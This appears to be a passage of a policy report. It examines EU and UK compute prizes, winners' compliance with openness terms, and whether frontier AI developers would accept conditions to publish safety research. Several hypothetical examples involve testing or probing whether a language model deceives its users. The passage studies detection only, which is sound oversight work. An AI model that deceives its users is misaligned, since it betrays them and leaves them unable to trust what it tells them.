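Tilde is the clearest success. It began training in March 2025 and released the model that September, 15 months after winning the prize but only about 12 months after gaining access to LUMI. The model card (the model's documentation page) lists the prize as the source of funding. The licence lets anyone use the model, even commercially, as long as they credit Tilde, so the company gave away more than it had to.

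Tilde also published a paper, although it only had to release the model. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that training took about 1.5 million GPU-hours, three quarters of the award. Tilde designed the model for European languages that other developers neglect, and human reviewers found up to ten times fewer language errors in its text than in text from leading comparable models.

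Lingua Custodia changed its name to Dragon LLM and released a model with 3.6 billion parameters, about an eighth of the required minimum. In its announcement, Dragon LLM (2025) described a new network architecture and made the code and this demonstration model public. The company promised larger versions, but its model card, *Dragon 3B Base alpha*, lists only 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions as the next step. Even the larger of these would be less than a quarter of the required size.

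A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of how much of the award went into this model:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

TildeOpen has 30.7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Dragon LLM's model has 3.6 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. Dragon LLM's model therefore needed about a fifth as much computation. If Dragon LLM got as much computation from each GPU-hour as Tilde did, the final training run took about 300,000 of its 2 million GPU-hours. Outsiders cannot tell from the released model whether the company spent the rest on experiments, failed runs or unreleased models, or left it unused.

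Textgain promised a model called CaLICO that would detect hate speech in all the EU's official languages. Textgain's chief executive, Guy De Pauw, said commercial language models refuse to process toxic language and that the company was building its own from scratch. Techzine's *Belgian Textgain develops LLM to detect hate speech* gave summer 2025 as the expected completion date.

Textgain has posted two CaLICO checkpoints on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at some point in its training, and each of these has 7 billion parameters. Their names include "olmo2-7B" and "stage1", which suggests that Textgain continued training OLMo 2, an existing open model, and that these are early versions. The company has posted no datasets there. At the time of the listing, the two checkpoints had 20 recent downloads in total.

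Textgain may have a good reason not to release a finished model, since a system trained on large amounts of hate speech might also be good at writing it. The option to publish findings instead would let Textgain report how well its detector works without releasing the detector.

Unbabel's delivery is the hardest to identify. *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe* (Martins, 2025), a talk to supercomputer users in March 2025, listed a model called TowerMoE as "coming soon" and linked it to the prize and to Leonardo. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the model process each token. The translation company TransPerfect bought Unbabel in August 2025.

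The closest match to the model Unbabel owed is EuroMoE, which it developed with eight universities and other partners. EuroLLM's *Model Card for EuroMoE-2.6B-A0.6B-Instruct-Preview* describes a mixture-of-experts model trained on 512 of Leonardo's chips. The card acknowledges European Union funding but does not mention the prize, so the connection is only probable. If EuroMoE is the model Unbabel owed, it is less than a tenth of the required size.

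Unbabel's researchers have released larger models, including the translation models in *Tower+* (2025) and the general-purpose model in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), but they credit other EuroHPC grants for them. The team released EuroLLM-22B with its web training data, instruction data and code, which is more than any prize winner released under the prize's name. These releases suggest that the prize's condition added little disclosure in Unbabel's case, because its researchers already published regularly.

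### Whether the winners complied

The compliance rate depends on how one reads the terms. If winners had to release a model of at least 30 billion parameters under an open licence, only Tilde clearly complied, a rate of one in four. If a public model of any size counts, the rate could be four in four, assuming EuroMoE was Unbabel's delivery and the unnamed licences allow non-commercial use. Dragon LLM could also argue that its code and technical blog post are research findings.

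The announcements allow the lenient reading because they set a minimum size for the model winners develop, not for what they publish. A company could develop a 30-billion-parameter model, keep it private, and publish a paper. But an official would then want evidence that the larger model exists, and none of the three companies with smaller public models has announced a larger one under the prize.

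The Commission does not seem to have treated the smaller size as a problem. The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* called Dragon's release a "milestone" and noted that larger versions were forthcoming. The Commission would find it awkward to accuse the company of breaking the terms after praising it in public.

They may also have been right to be lenient, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's value. EuroLLM-22B often matches or beats Apertus-70B, a fully open Swiss model more than three times its size. Dragon LLM set out to make models that need less computing, and a minimum size discourages that kind of research. A better rule might have required a minimum score on tests of the languages or tasks in the winner's proposal.

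When a prize winner is sold, it becomes less clear who must still deliver the model. TransPerfect bought Unbabel 14 months after the award, and in March 2026 the French cloud company OVHcloud (2026) signed an agreement to buy Dragon LLM. A company normally keeps its obligations when its shares change hands, but the new owner may have different plans for its models and staff. A publication condition should specify what happens in a sale, especially since prize-winning start-ups attract buyers.

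These sales are also weak evidence against the claim that openness drives investors away. Both companies found buyers after publishing models, and OVHcloud mentioned the EU prize in its announcement. Two cases cannot show whether the companies would have sold for more if they had kept everything secret.

### Why openness was affordable

The winners could release their models openly and still make money because they sell more than the model itself. Tilde released a base model, which predicts text but has not been trained to follow instructions. The company then planned to build a specialised translation model on it, and in February 2026 it added TildeOpen to its own translation service. Competitors can use the same base model, but they don't get Tilde's customers or translation data.

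Unbabel had followed a similar strategy before the prize. Martins credited two families of open models, Tower and EuroLLM, with leading to a new commercial product. He also recommended that the EU's AI factories "encourage / require open science", including open models, data and code, which is a stricter condition than the one his company, a prize winner, had accepted. His main complaint about public compute was that the process is slow, since six months is a long time in AI to wait for peer review.

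The same strategy would be harder for a frontier developer, whose product is direct access to its general-purpose model. If the developer released the weights, cloud providers could run the model and compete on price. The experience of small European translation companies is therefore better evidence about start-ups than about OpenAI or Anthropic.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The Commission opened the second competition in February 2026, with one winner and a much larger task. The model must have at least 400 billion parameters, more than 13 times the earlier minimum. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, gives these main rules:

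- The applicant must be an industrial company established in the EU and under EU control. Academic partners may join a consortium, but a private company must lead it.
- The applicant must already have developed models with more than 100 billion parameters and have expertise in all the EU's official languages.
- The model must have a modular design, such as a mixture of experts, and comply with the EU AI Act.
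- The model must follow "Open Science principles", including open weights and an open architecture.

In return, the winner gets up to 2.5 percent of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for a year, along with support from the AI factories. EuroHPC JU said the winner could use one or more of its AI-optimised machines.

Requiring open weights fixes two weaknesses of the earlier prize. The winner can no longer publish a paper instead of the model, and the rules Cineca lists do not limit the licence to non-commercial use. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission wrote that it expected businesses, as well as scientists and public authorities, to have access to the results. A licence that kept businesses from using the model would defeat this purpose. But the Commission again used the word "expected", so the contract with the winner will need firmer wording.

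The new rules may require less disclosure about methods, though. Requiring an open architecture adds little to requiring open weights, because nobody can run a model without knowing its design. Neither requirement clearly covers the training data, the order in which the developer used it, or the results of safety tests. "Open Science principles" could cover all of these, but only if the detailed terms define the phrase.

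The minimum size could also cause disputes. The Commission asked for a "computational capacity equivalent to" 400 billion parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model can have many more parameters than it uses for each token. EuroMoE, for instance, has 2.6 billion but uses only 0.6 billion. A developer could also claim that a smaller model with an efficient design is "equivalent" to a larger one. After the first prize, the Commission has good reason to settle how it will measure size before the model is due.

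The eligibility rules exclude the best-known frontier developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because they are not under EU control. The competition can therefore show whether a European company will open a large model in return for compute, but not whether the companies with the strongest models would.

### The EUROPA consortium

On 19 June 2026, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Its model will cover all 24 official EU languages. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) calls the project open-source and promises that the model will be "openly available", but specifies no licence or delivery date.

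The choice of licence could make a large difference. Apache 2.0 would let anyone use, change and sell the model. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models, but Meta wrote its own licence for them, which restricts how the largest companies can use them. Officials could describe a model under either licence as "openly available", but many people would call only the Apache-licensed one open source.

Domyn has experience with both large models and open ones. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two earlier systems, with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, which Domyn offers through the chipmaker Nvidia. Under its former name, iGenius, the company trained a 9-billion-parameter model on Leonardo and announced it as fully open source in *Introducing Italia* (2024). Domyn aims its work at regulated industries such as finance and defence. It may plan to give away the general model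 and charge customers for specialised versions, as Tilde does.

It is too early to judge whether EUROPA will deliver. If it takes as long as Tilde did, it will release its model 15 months after the award, in September 2027. It could well take longer, because a model with 400 billion parameters is much harder to train than one with 30 billion.

### National programmes in South Korea, Japan and India

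Several Asian governments also help companies build large models. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry selected five teams to develop national models, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research. It offered chips, data and help with recruitment, and planned to eliminate teams in stages. LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have since released the weights of large models. Unlike the winners of the first EU prize, LG and SK Telecom are big enough to buy many chips themselves.

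Japan's economy ministry launched its GENIAC programme in 2024 to subsidise computing for model developers. The programme also brings the developers together to share what they have learned. This can spread knowledge of methods that releasing weights alone would not, but people outside the programme may not hear about it.

The Indian government offers developers subsidised chips through its IndiaAI Mission. In April 2025, it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model, and Sarvam has since released model weights.

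These releases show that a company can receive state support and publish its model openly, but not that the support depended on publication. A company may release a model to attract developers or gain prestige at home. One would have to read the funding agreement to know whether the government required the release, and in particular whether the company could have kept the chips if it had refused to publish.

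### Open weights and published methods

Requiring developers to release weights produces a different kind of knowledge from requiring them to publish methods. The European Open Source AI Index assesses weights, code, documentation, papers and licences separately. For example, it credits EuroLLM-22B for open weights and a preprint but found no datasheet describing its training data.

TildeOpen shows what a paper can add, because its weights came out about six months before the paper. The model card gives the network's size and the three phases of training. In the paper, Bergmanis and colleagues also explain where the data came from, how they filtered it and what went wrong. They had to lower the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, because training kept becoming unstable. Knowing this could save another team a lot of computing time, but they could not work it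 out from the weights.

The paper also reports that, to remove propaganda, the researchers sorted the Russian-language documents into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues, about 5 percent of the Russian documents. This affects what the model knows. A user who noticed that the model was weak on Russian history might suspect a gap in the data, but would have trouble finding the cause by testing.

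A paper can also include less flattering results than a model card. Tilde's model card shows TildeOpen doing better on average than Google's Gemma 2 on reading and grammar, but leaves Gemma 2 out of the three knowledge tests. The paper by Bergmanis and colleagues includes it, and Gemma 2 beats TildeOpen on all three by about 5 to 9 percentage points. The omission may be innocent, since parts of the card are unfinished, but a reader who saw only the card would get too favourable an impression of TildeOpen.

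Publishing a model's weights means outsiders don't have to trust the developer's account. Anyone with enough computing power can run TildeOpen on new questions, check its Latvian grammar or compare it with a newer model. They can also correct simple mistakes in the documentation. The EuroMoE card gives the model's size as 2.6 billion parameters in one place and 22 billion in another, but anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. If Unbabel had published only a paper with the same error, readers would have had to ask the company.

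For safety research, neither a duty to release weights nor a duty to publish a paper is enough by itself. Tilde warns that its base model has no safety training, and a developer could meet a duty to release weights without running any safety tests. Outsiders could run their own tests, but they would have to rediscover problems the developer might already know about. A paper could describe those problems immediately, but other researchers would need access to the model to confirm them.

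Releasing a model's weights also carries different risks from publishing a paper. A developer can leave a dangerous detail out of a paper, but it cannot recall weights once people have copied them, and users can remove safety training from an open model. A funder that mainly wants to learn how models fail should therefore require the developer to publish its safety tests and results, and consider separately whether to require the weights. If a model is too dangerous to release, the funder could arrange supervised access for outside testers. The EU's two prizes do not clearly require published safety results or supervised access, so a winner could release a very capable model and keep its most important safety findings private.

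## Estimating whether a frontier developer would accept the condition

The small companies that won the first European prize accepted an openness requirement in return for computing time that few firms of their size could have bought. A frontier developer would face the same kind of choice, but it has far more compute of its own and probably more to lose by publishing.

### The acceptance test

A developer that acts in its own interest will accept a publication condition if

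V > C + L

where V is the value of the resource to the developer, C is the cost of compliance and L is the expected loss from disclosure.

If a developer can buy the same computing time elsewhere, V is no higher than the market price, however profitable the research turns out to be, because a free award saves the developer only the purchase price. V is easy to overestimate because AI researchers value compute very highly. In an OpenAI survey of 101 people, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to the best AI agents.

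C includes the staff time needed to write a proposal, move code to an unfamiliar machine, negotiate terms and file reports. It can also include the harm from revealing plans, since the applicants who review the proposal in the UK government's open access call might include a competitor.

L depends on what the project finds:

L = p × K

Here p is the probability that the project produces something the company would otherwise keep secret, and K is the harm to the company from publishing it, such as lost sales or a lost lead over rivals. L can be negative if publication helps the company hire researchers or win customers.

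### The largest British award in context

The largest award in the British open access call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would occupy all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips for almost 11 days. Each chip contains an Nvidia H100, a widely rented AI processor, so H100 rental prices give a reasonable estimate of the award's value. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gives an index price of $2.82 per GPU-hour. At that price, the award is worth about $3.9 million.

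List prices are higher. In October 2026, IntuitionLabs found rates from $3.99 at two smaller cloud providers to $6.88 for on-demand use at Amazon, which would make the award worth between $5.6 million and $9.6 million. A frontier developer rents in bulk and probably pays less than list price, so the lower valuation fits its case better.

The award looks much smaller beside a private data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a profile by a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, estimates that this site in Memphis has 946 megawatts of IT power, meaning electricity for the computing hardware. The power can be converted into chips:

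number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

The first part of the site had about 110,000 chips and 239 megawatts, or 2.2 kilowatts per chip including supporting hardware. If the rest of the site is similar, its 946 megawatts would supply about 435,000 chips. These chips are newer than Isambard-AI's, and by Epoch AI's figures each does the work of about two and a half H100s. The whole site is equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s and could use up the largest British award in 75 minutes.

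Calculating from Isambard-AI's planned power use gives a similar result. Its designers planned for about 5 megawatts, according to slides hosted by STFC, a British research council. That is a little over 0.9 kilowatts per chip, so 946 megawatts would run about a million such chips, and the award would last 82 minutes.

These figures are rough. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of the power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the award might last from 55 to 105 minutes. By November 2026 Colossus 2 was the second largest site, behind an estimated 1,037-megawatt site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

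EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $70.7 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, due in the 12 months after September 2026, or about $8 million an hour. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, according to The Rundown AI, which cites OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The British award would pay for that level of use by six or seven researchers for a working year.

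| Point of comparison | Equivalent of the largest British award |
|---|---|
| All of Isambard-AI | 10.7 days |
| All of Colossus 2 | 75 minutes |
| Anthropic's obligations for the year from October 2026 | 29 minutes |
| Agent use by one median OpenAI researcher | 1,645 days |

The last row probably understates what the award could do, because the $2,400 is based on OpenAI's customer prices, and running the agents presumably costs the company less.

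The gap is also widening. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, in 14 months the largest site will be able to do the computing covered by an award of the same size in a quarter of the time it would take now.

### Selection and added disclosure

A developer does not have to offer its most sensitive work. Suppose it has ten safety projects suited to a public machine and already plans to publish four and keep six private. If it applies with one of the four, its expected loss from disclosure is zero, and it should accept the condition whenever V is greater than C. It then publishes on time, and the funder records full compliance. But the condition has added no disclosure, because the developer already planned to publish that project.

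Acceptance therefore shows only that the developer expected to lose little by publishing that project. The award might even help the developer's secret work, since it frees up to $3.9 million of the developer's own budget to spend on one of the other six projects.

A developer can't reliably limit its use of public resources to work it would publish anyway, because it has to choose the project before it knows the results. It might intend to publish a safety test only if the model does well. A firm duty to publish would then add disclosure when the model does badly, which is when other developers and regulators most need to know the results. The duty could also make the developer publish sooner or release data it would have left out of its paper.

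A refusal can be more informative than an acceptance. If a company turns down a $3.9 million award because of the condition, and compliance would have cost $0.5 million, it apparently expected the disclosure itself to cost more than $3.4 million. Funders rarely see such refusals, though, because a company that dislikes the terms doesn't apply.

### A safety test at a frontier developer

Suppose a frontier developer considers using the largest British award, worth $3.9 million, to test whether its new model deceives users. Complying with the publication condition would cost $0.5 million. There is a 20 percent chance of a result that the company would prefer to hide, and publishing that result would cost it $50 million in lost business, so the expected loss is 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million. The total expected cost of $10.5 million exceeds the value of the award, so the company should refuse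 it and run the test on its own chips.

The $50 million is a guess, but the test can also be solved for the loss at which the company would be indifferent:

K = (V − C) ÷ p = ($3.9 million − $0.5 million) ÷ 0.2 = $17 million

In May 2026, Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion in annual revenue, according to Roytburg (2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). At that rate, it takes in $17 million in less than four hours. The award would therefore not be worth having if a bad result cost a company of this size even a few hours' revenue.

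A frontier developer might not qualify, whether or not it would accept the condition. Applicants to the open access call had to show that their research depended on access to more compute and fit priorities such as fusion energy and medical research. Such a developer would find it difficult to argue that its research needed more compute, and much safety research would have to qualify under the broad heading of AI for scientific discovery.

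### A start-up and a university group

A start-up has much less compute, so a smaller award can matter to it. UKRI describes a Rapid Access route that offers 20,000 GPU-hours, worth about $56,000 at the index price. Suppose the start-up has a new training method worth $1 million to it as a secret, and a paper would have a 10 percent chance of letting a competitor copy it. The expected loss is $100,000, which is more than the award is worth, so the start-up should refuse. If the award were a million GPU-hours, the most that Sovereign AI offers, it would be worth $2.8 million and the start-up should accept.

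A university group would nearly always accept the condition. It wants to publish anyway, and the Gateway route, which UKRI also describes, offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, worth about $28,000. Some universities also have no other way to do the work. The 2025 call for university researchers, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, required applicants to provide some evidence that they were limited by compute rather than expertise.

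All the values of C and L in this table are assumptions, and V uses the $2.82 index price.

| Applicant and project | V | C | L | Accepts? | Added disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer, work it would publish anyway | $3.9 million | $0.5 million | $0 | Yes | None |
| Frontier developer, safety test that might embarrass it | $3.9 million | $0.5 million | $10 million | No | None |
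| Start-up, secret method, 20,000 GPU-hours | $56,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | No | None |
| Start-up, secret method, 1 million GPU-hours | $2.8 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | Yes | The method |
| University group, ordinary research | $28,000 | $2,000 | Below zero | Yes | Little, perhaps some code or a failed experiment |

The condition changes what becomes public only in the fourth row, where the applicant has a secret and the award is large enough to persuade the applicant to publish it. This is another reason to base the terms on the award's size rather than the applicant's legal status.

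The start-up's V is less certain than it appears in the table. If the start-up could never have paid for the computing time, the award could be worth more than the market price, depending on how much it improves the company's chances of survival. It could also be worth less if the start-up has no urgent use for that many hours.

### A shortage of chips

Frontier developers sometimes cannot get enough compute at any reasonable price. Anthropic planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annual rate of 80-fold. After usage limits frustrated customers, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged "difficulties with compute" (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). SemiAnalysis listed on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April, and its *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise in H100 rental prices.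 The pressure continued into September, when Albergotti's *OpenAI's new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck* (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI.

A 40 percent price rise would not change the developer's decision in the example. It would raise V from $3.9 million to about $5.5 million, still well below $10.5 million. The developer would accept only if an hour on one chip were worth at least $7.50 to it.

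Anthropic may have paid about that much. In May 2026 it leased all of Colossus 1, an older data centre with about 220,000 chips, from SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* gives the widely reported price as $1.25 billion a month. If this paid for Colossus 1 alone, it comes to about $7.80 per GPU-hour. But Antoine Chkaiban, a New Street Research analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, estimated $3 billion to $4 billion a year, or about $2 per GPU-hour at most. The developer would narrowly accept the condition at the higher price but not at the lower one.

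The larger problem is that Isambard-AI would be little help to a company that needs 220,000 chips within a month, because it has only a fortieth as many. A full year of its time would equal about 43 hours of Colossus 2, and the open access call's entire budget of 8 million GPU-hours would equal about seven hours.

Access to public compute may also be interrupted in a crisis, a risk that private leases share. The British government can pause a project's access to make room for urgent national needs, though it promises as much notice as possible. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the Colossus 1 agreement runs for 180 days, after which either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. He also said he might need the chips back if compute became very scarce.

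Displacing other projects would also do more harm during a shortage, because academics and start-ups that lost compute time to a frontier developer would have even fewer alternatives.

### Land and electricity

Large data centres need sites, permits and a lot of electricity, and governments control or influence all of these. xAI's Colossus 2 has more power capacity than the city of San Diego uses on average. To get it running quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just over the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there, according to Epoch AI.

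A rough calculation shows how much a faster connection could be worth. A site the size of Colossus 2, at the H100 index price, would earn:

1,112,000 × 730 hours × $2.82 ≈ $2.3 billion a month

This is about 580 times the value of the largest British award. The figure overstates the gain from opening a month earlier, because the owner would have to pay for electricity and might have used the chips elsewhere in the meantime. But even 1 percent of it, $23 million, is more than twice the $10.5 million in the example. A developer that refused to publish a safety test in return for GPU-hours might agree to publish one in return for a grid connection.

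The US government has already attached a safety-related term to a resource that frontier developers wanted, but the term concerned evaluation rather than publication. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for large AI data centres, and the order provided for evaluation of the national security implications of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July, though the Department of Energy went on to offer land at four of its own sites.

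A condition on a site could also make it harder for a developer to choose which work the condition covers. An allocation covers one project that the developer chooses, while a lease could cover every model trained at the data centre. The developer might still move its most sensitive research to another site, and a developer with several data centres could do so easily.

The company that holds the lease is often not the developer. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them too. A publication duty on the owner would not cover Anthropic's research unless the owner had to include the same duty in its customer contracts. Some customers would then prefer a compute provider without such terms.

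Governments also compete for data centres. If one state asks for published safety tests and its neighbour asks for nothing, a developer will weigh that difference along with power prices and construction time. National governments have more leverage than states, especially over federal land, but they usually want the data centres built quickly and may not risk a delay over publication.

### Government data, expertise and secure facilities

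GPU-hours are worth no more to a developer than their market price, but some government resources have no market price. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone design a nuclear weapon needs experts with access to classified information, and it cannot hire a private laboratory with the same knowledge and legal authority. National laboratories also have decades of experimental data and scientists who can tell whether a model's answer to a specialised question is right.

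Such a resource could be highly valuable if it shortened the time to a release. Suppose a developer earned $40 billion a year and a new model brought in a tenth of that. Each day saved by access to a secure test facility would then be worth about $11 million, slightly more than the cost of accepting the condition in the earlier example. This is one reason to think a short period of expert help could be a stronger incentive than a million GPU-hours.

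The resources that give the government the most leverage are often the hardest to combine with publication. The government would want to keep the details of a test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge secret. It could ask the company to publish whether the model passed, which safeguards were active during the test and what the company changed afterwards, but other researchers could not check these claims. Scientific datasets are easier, because a team can usually describe how a model performed on them without releasing the data.

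The government's bargaining position also depends on how much it wants the company's help. A government laboratory that wants a frontier model for its own research may not want to lose access over a publication clause. The draft terms for the Genesis Mission, which let companies keep many results confidential while working with laboratory scientists, suggest that the Department of Energy has so far not used its bargaining power to insist on open publication.

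### Frontier employees on an academic's allocation

A frontier developer might also use public compute indirectly, by letting its staff join a university project. In *AIRR Compute Opportunity*, UKRI welcomed collaborative projects and asked for strong collaboration across disciplines, sectors and institutions. A professor could therefore lead a project on detecting deception in language models and include two researchers from a frontier developer.

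When a professor and a developer collaborate on an award, the professor values the award highly and has no objection to publishing. The developer gets little value from the computing time but may want the professor's ideas or a chance to recruit students, and it can choose which staff and questions to contribute. Its legal department will probably approve the collaboration only if it already considers the topic safe to publish.

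The condition could still partly bind the developer. The application must list every team member who will use the machine, and the published Isambard-AI contract has each user accept its terms on behalf of an institution. If the developer's researchers log in, the developer would probably have to allow publication of the results they produce on the machine. It would not have to publish related experiments that the same researchers run on its own chips.

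An employee can also advise the project without using the machine, and the requirement to list users would not clearly apply. If the adviser suggests a test because the company has privately found that it exposes a weakness, the university's paper may reveal that weakness. This would add to what is public, but the company's earlier finding would stay private. To learn about such links, a funder would have to ask for the names of all contributors and their employers.

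This is still a plausible way for public compute to increase what outsiders know about frontier models. They would learn more mainly because the professor is free to publish a study that the company might have kept internal. The company would also have to cooperate, because an academic needs its permission to examine an unreleased model.

### Can conditions reach frontier developers?

Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, offers the best support for the view that governments can get a frontier developer to accept the condition. He told Roytburg that whoever controls the data centre "really does control the application of artificial intelligence right now". Moore was discussing SpaceX's power over Anthropic, not public compute, but his reasoning extends to governments. Frontier developers need chips and electricity, and when they run short, as they sometimes do, a supplier can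 set conditions as well as charge money.

The Colossus 1 lease seems to be an example of a frontier developer accepting a condition in exchange for compute. Musk said that SpaceX could reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", though it is unclear whether the contract contains this right. If it does, Anthropic, a leading developer, accepted a condition on its models' behaviour from a competitor's owner because it needed the chips. A company might find a duty to publish safety tests less alarming than a vague right to take away its data centre.

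The Biden administration acted on a similar view when it tied access to federal land to model evaluations. This gives a developer a stronger reason to accept conditions than ordinary compute programmes do, because land and power can be worth billions of dollars to it, while an award of GPU-hours is worth only millions.

The first reason to doubt that a frontier developer would accept the condition is the limited size of public machines. Interface, a European think tank, concluded that the EU's AI factories can support research and medium-sized models but cannot match private supercomputers or the flexibility of commercial clouds, where customers can pay to avoid bottlenecks. Interface was writing about support for business, not publication, but its finding implies that a frontier developer has little reason to accept a condition on using these machines. The factories also reserve much of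 their free computing time for researchers and smaller companies.

Larger public machines would only partly address this. The planned European gigafactories would have up to 100,000 AI chips each. Depending on the type of chip, one gigafactory would have between a tenth and a quarter of the capacity that Colossus 2 had in August 2026, and a single developer would get only part of that capacity. Developers are also trying to depend less on their suppliers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres.

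On GPU-hours alone, the sceptics seem to be right. Under any plausible assumptions about the cost of compliance and the chance of a bad result, $3.9 million is too little to matter to a company that commits twice as much every hour. Moore's argument is about control of a resource the developer cannot replace in time, and no current public compute programme has enough chips to qualify. Land, electricity and classified expertise might qualify, so the disagreement is mostly about whether governments would attach the condition to them.

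Three pieces of evidence would help settle whether a frontier developer would accept the condition. The text of the Colossus 1 lease would show whether one has actually accepted a condition on its conduct in return for compute. The leases for data centres on federal land would show whether the government asks for anything beyond rent and construction, and whether such terms bind the developers that use the site. The number of months a public site saves over a private one also matters, because a developer with an equally fast alternative can refuse any condition.

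How much developers lose by disclosing their safety research (L) is the hardest fact to obtain. If most unpublished results stay private because nobody has time to write them up, L is small and a modest incentive could get them published. If developers withhold them because publication would hurt sales or help competitors, a government would have to offer something far more valuable than time on a supercomputer. Only the developers know which explanation is closer to the truth, and they have little reason to say so while a government is deciding what to offer them.

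## Writing and enforcing a publication condition for safety research

A government that offers anything in return for openness needs terms that state exactly what the recipient must do. Several published proposals link public computing or research money to openness or AI safety, but most leave those terms for later.

### Published proposals

*Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021), an early blueprint for what became NAIRR, discusses openness in the most detail. It recommended that the US government "consider" requiring researchers to share their outputs under an open licence, but did not specify which outputs, the deadline or the penalty for not sharing. It also proposed access only for academic and non-profit researchers and some government agencies, so the condition would not have applied to a frontier developer.

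Requiring open release could discourage companies from turning research into products, expose private data or help attackers. It could also raise a legal problem. The Bayh-Dole Act lets universities keep patents on inventions they make with federal funding, and an agency cannot change that by itself. Patents can cover code, so requiring an open-source licence for code might conflict with the Act. Agencies have more freedom over copyright and data, and the US Department of Labor already requires open licences for work it funds.

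An early version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* gave CalCompute, a planned public AI computing cluster, a "primary focus" on research into deploying large AI models safely and on equitable innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. A year later he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which kept CalCompute but gave it the broader aim of advancing "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" AI. The law doesn't require CalCompute's users to publish anything.

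The rules for users are still undecided. The California Legislature asked a 14-member consortium to recommend them, including how to choose users and projects, in a report due by 1 January 2027. However, this part of the law takes effect only when the state funds it, and the legislature has not yet provided the money, according to *Primary Documents*, a web page from a campaign for the cluster. If the work goes ahead, the consortium could recommend a publication condition.

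The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, runs a fund specifically for safety research. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports over £27 million in awards to more than 60 projects on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. Recipients can also get cloud computing, for which the UK government announced up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services credits.

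The Alignment Project has no general duty to publish. In the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), officials told applicants they would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the type of project and its funder. Teams may deliver papers, code, experiments, services or prototypes, so a team could finish its project without writing a paper. The institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* does ask applicants how they will share their findings, and assessors consider the answer.

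Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the project's funders. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a grant of $7.5 million. Helping to fund other people's safety research does not oblige these companies to publish their own. Deciding restrictions case by case could become awkward if a funded project found a fault in a funder's model. AISI could prevent this by publishing a rule that no funder may block a result.

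A newer British scheme, announced in *Open Source AI Builder Pack* (Alford, 2026), offers hackathon teams 160,000 GPU-hours on the AI Research Resource to build open-source AI tools. Each project gets 10,000 to 20,000 GPU-hours, so there is enough for 8 to 16 projects. The announcement doesn't specify a licence, a release date or what happens if a team keeps its tool private.

Ordinary British research grants have firmer terms than any of these proposals. Under UKRI's standard conditions, the grant holder "shall" publish the results in line with normal academic practice and UKRI's open access policy. But normal academic practice lets researchers decide which results to write up and how long to take.

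### The project boundary

A drafter should first decide which work the condition covers. For example, a university and a frontier developer might jointly request 200,000 GPU-hours, worth about £625,000 at the British government's valuation, for six months of interpretability research. The team would build a probe, a small program that reads a language model's internal activity, and use it to detect when the model is deceiving its user. The company would contribute two researchers and an unreleased model.

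The narrowest boundary would cover only what the team runs on the public machine. The funder could check this easily from the machine's logs, but the company could run the most revealing test on its own chips and keep the result private. The broadest would cover all of the company's research on deception, which few companies would accept for £625,000 of computing time.

The approved research plan is a better boundary. Before computing starts, the team lists each experiment, the question it should answer and the models it will use. The condition then covers those experiments wherever the team runs them. The team may add or drop experiments as it learns more, but it has to record the changes. This boundary takes more work to check than a machine's logs, but it is much harder to evade.

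### The constitutional limit in the United States

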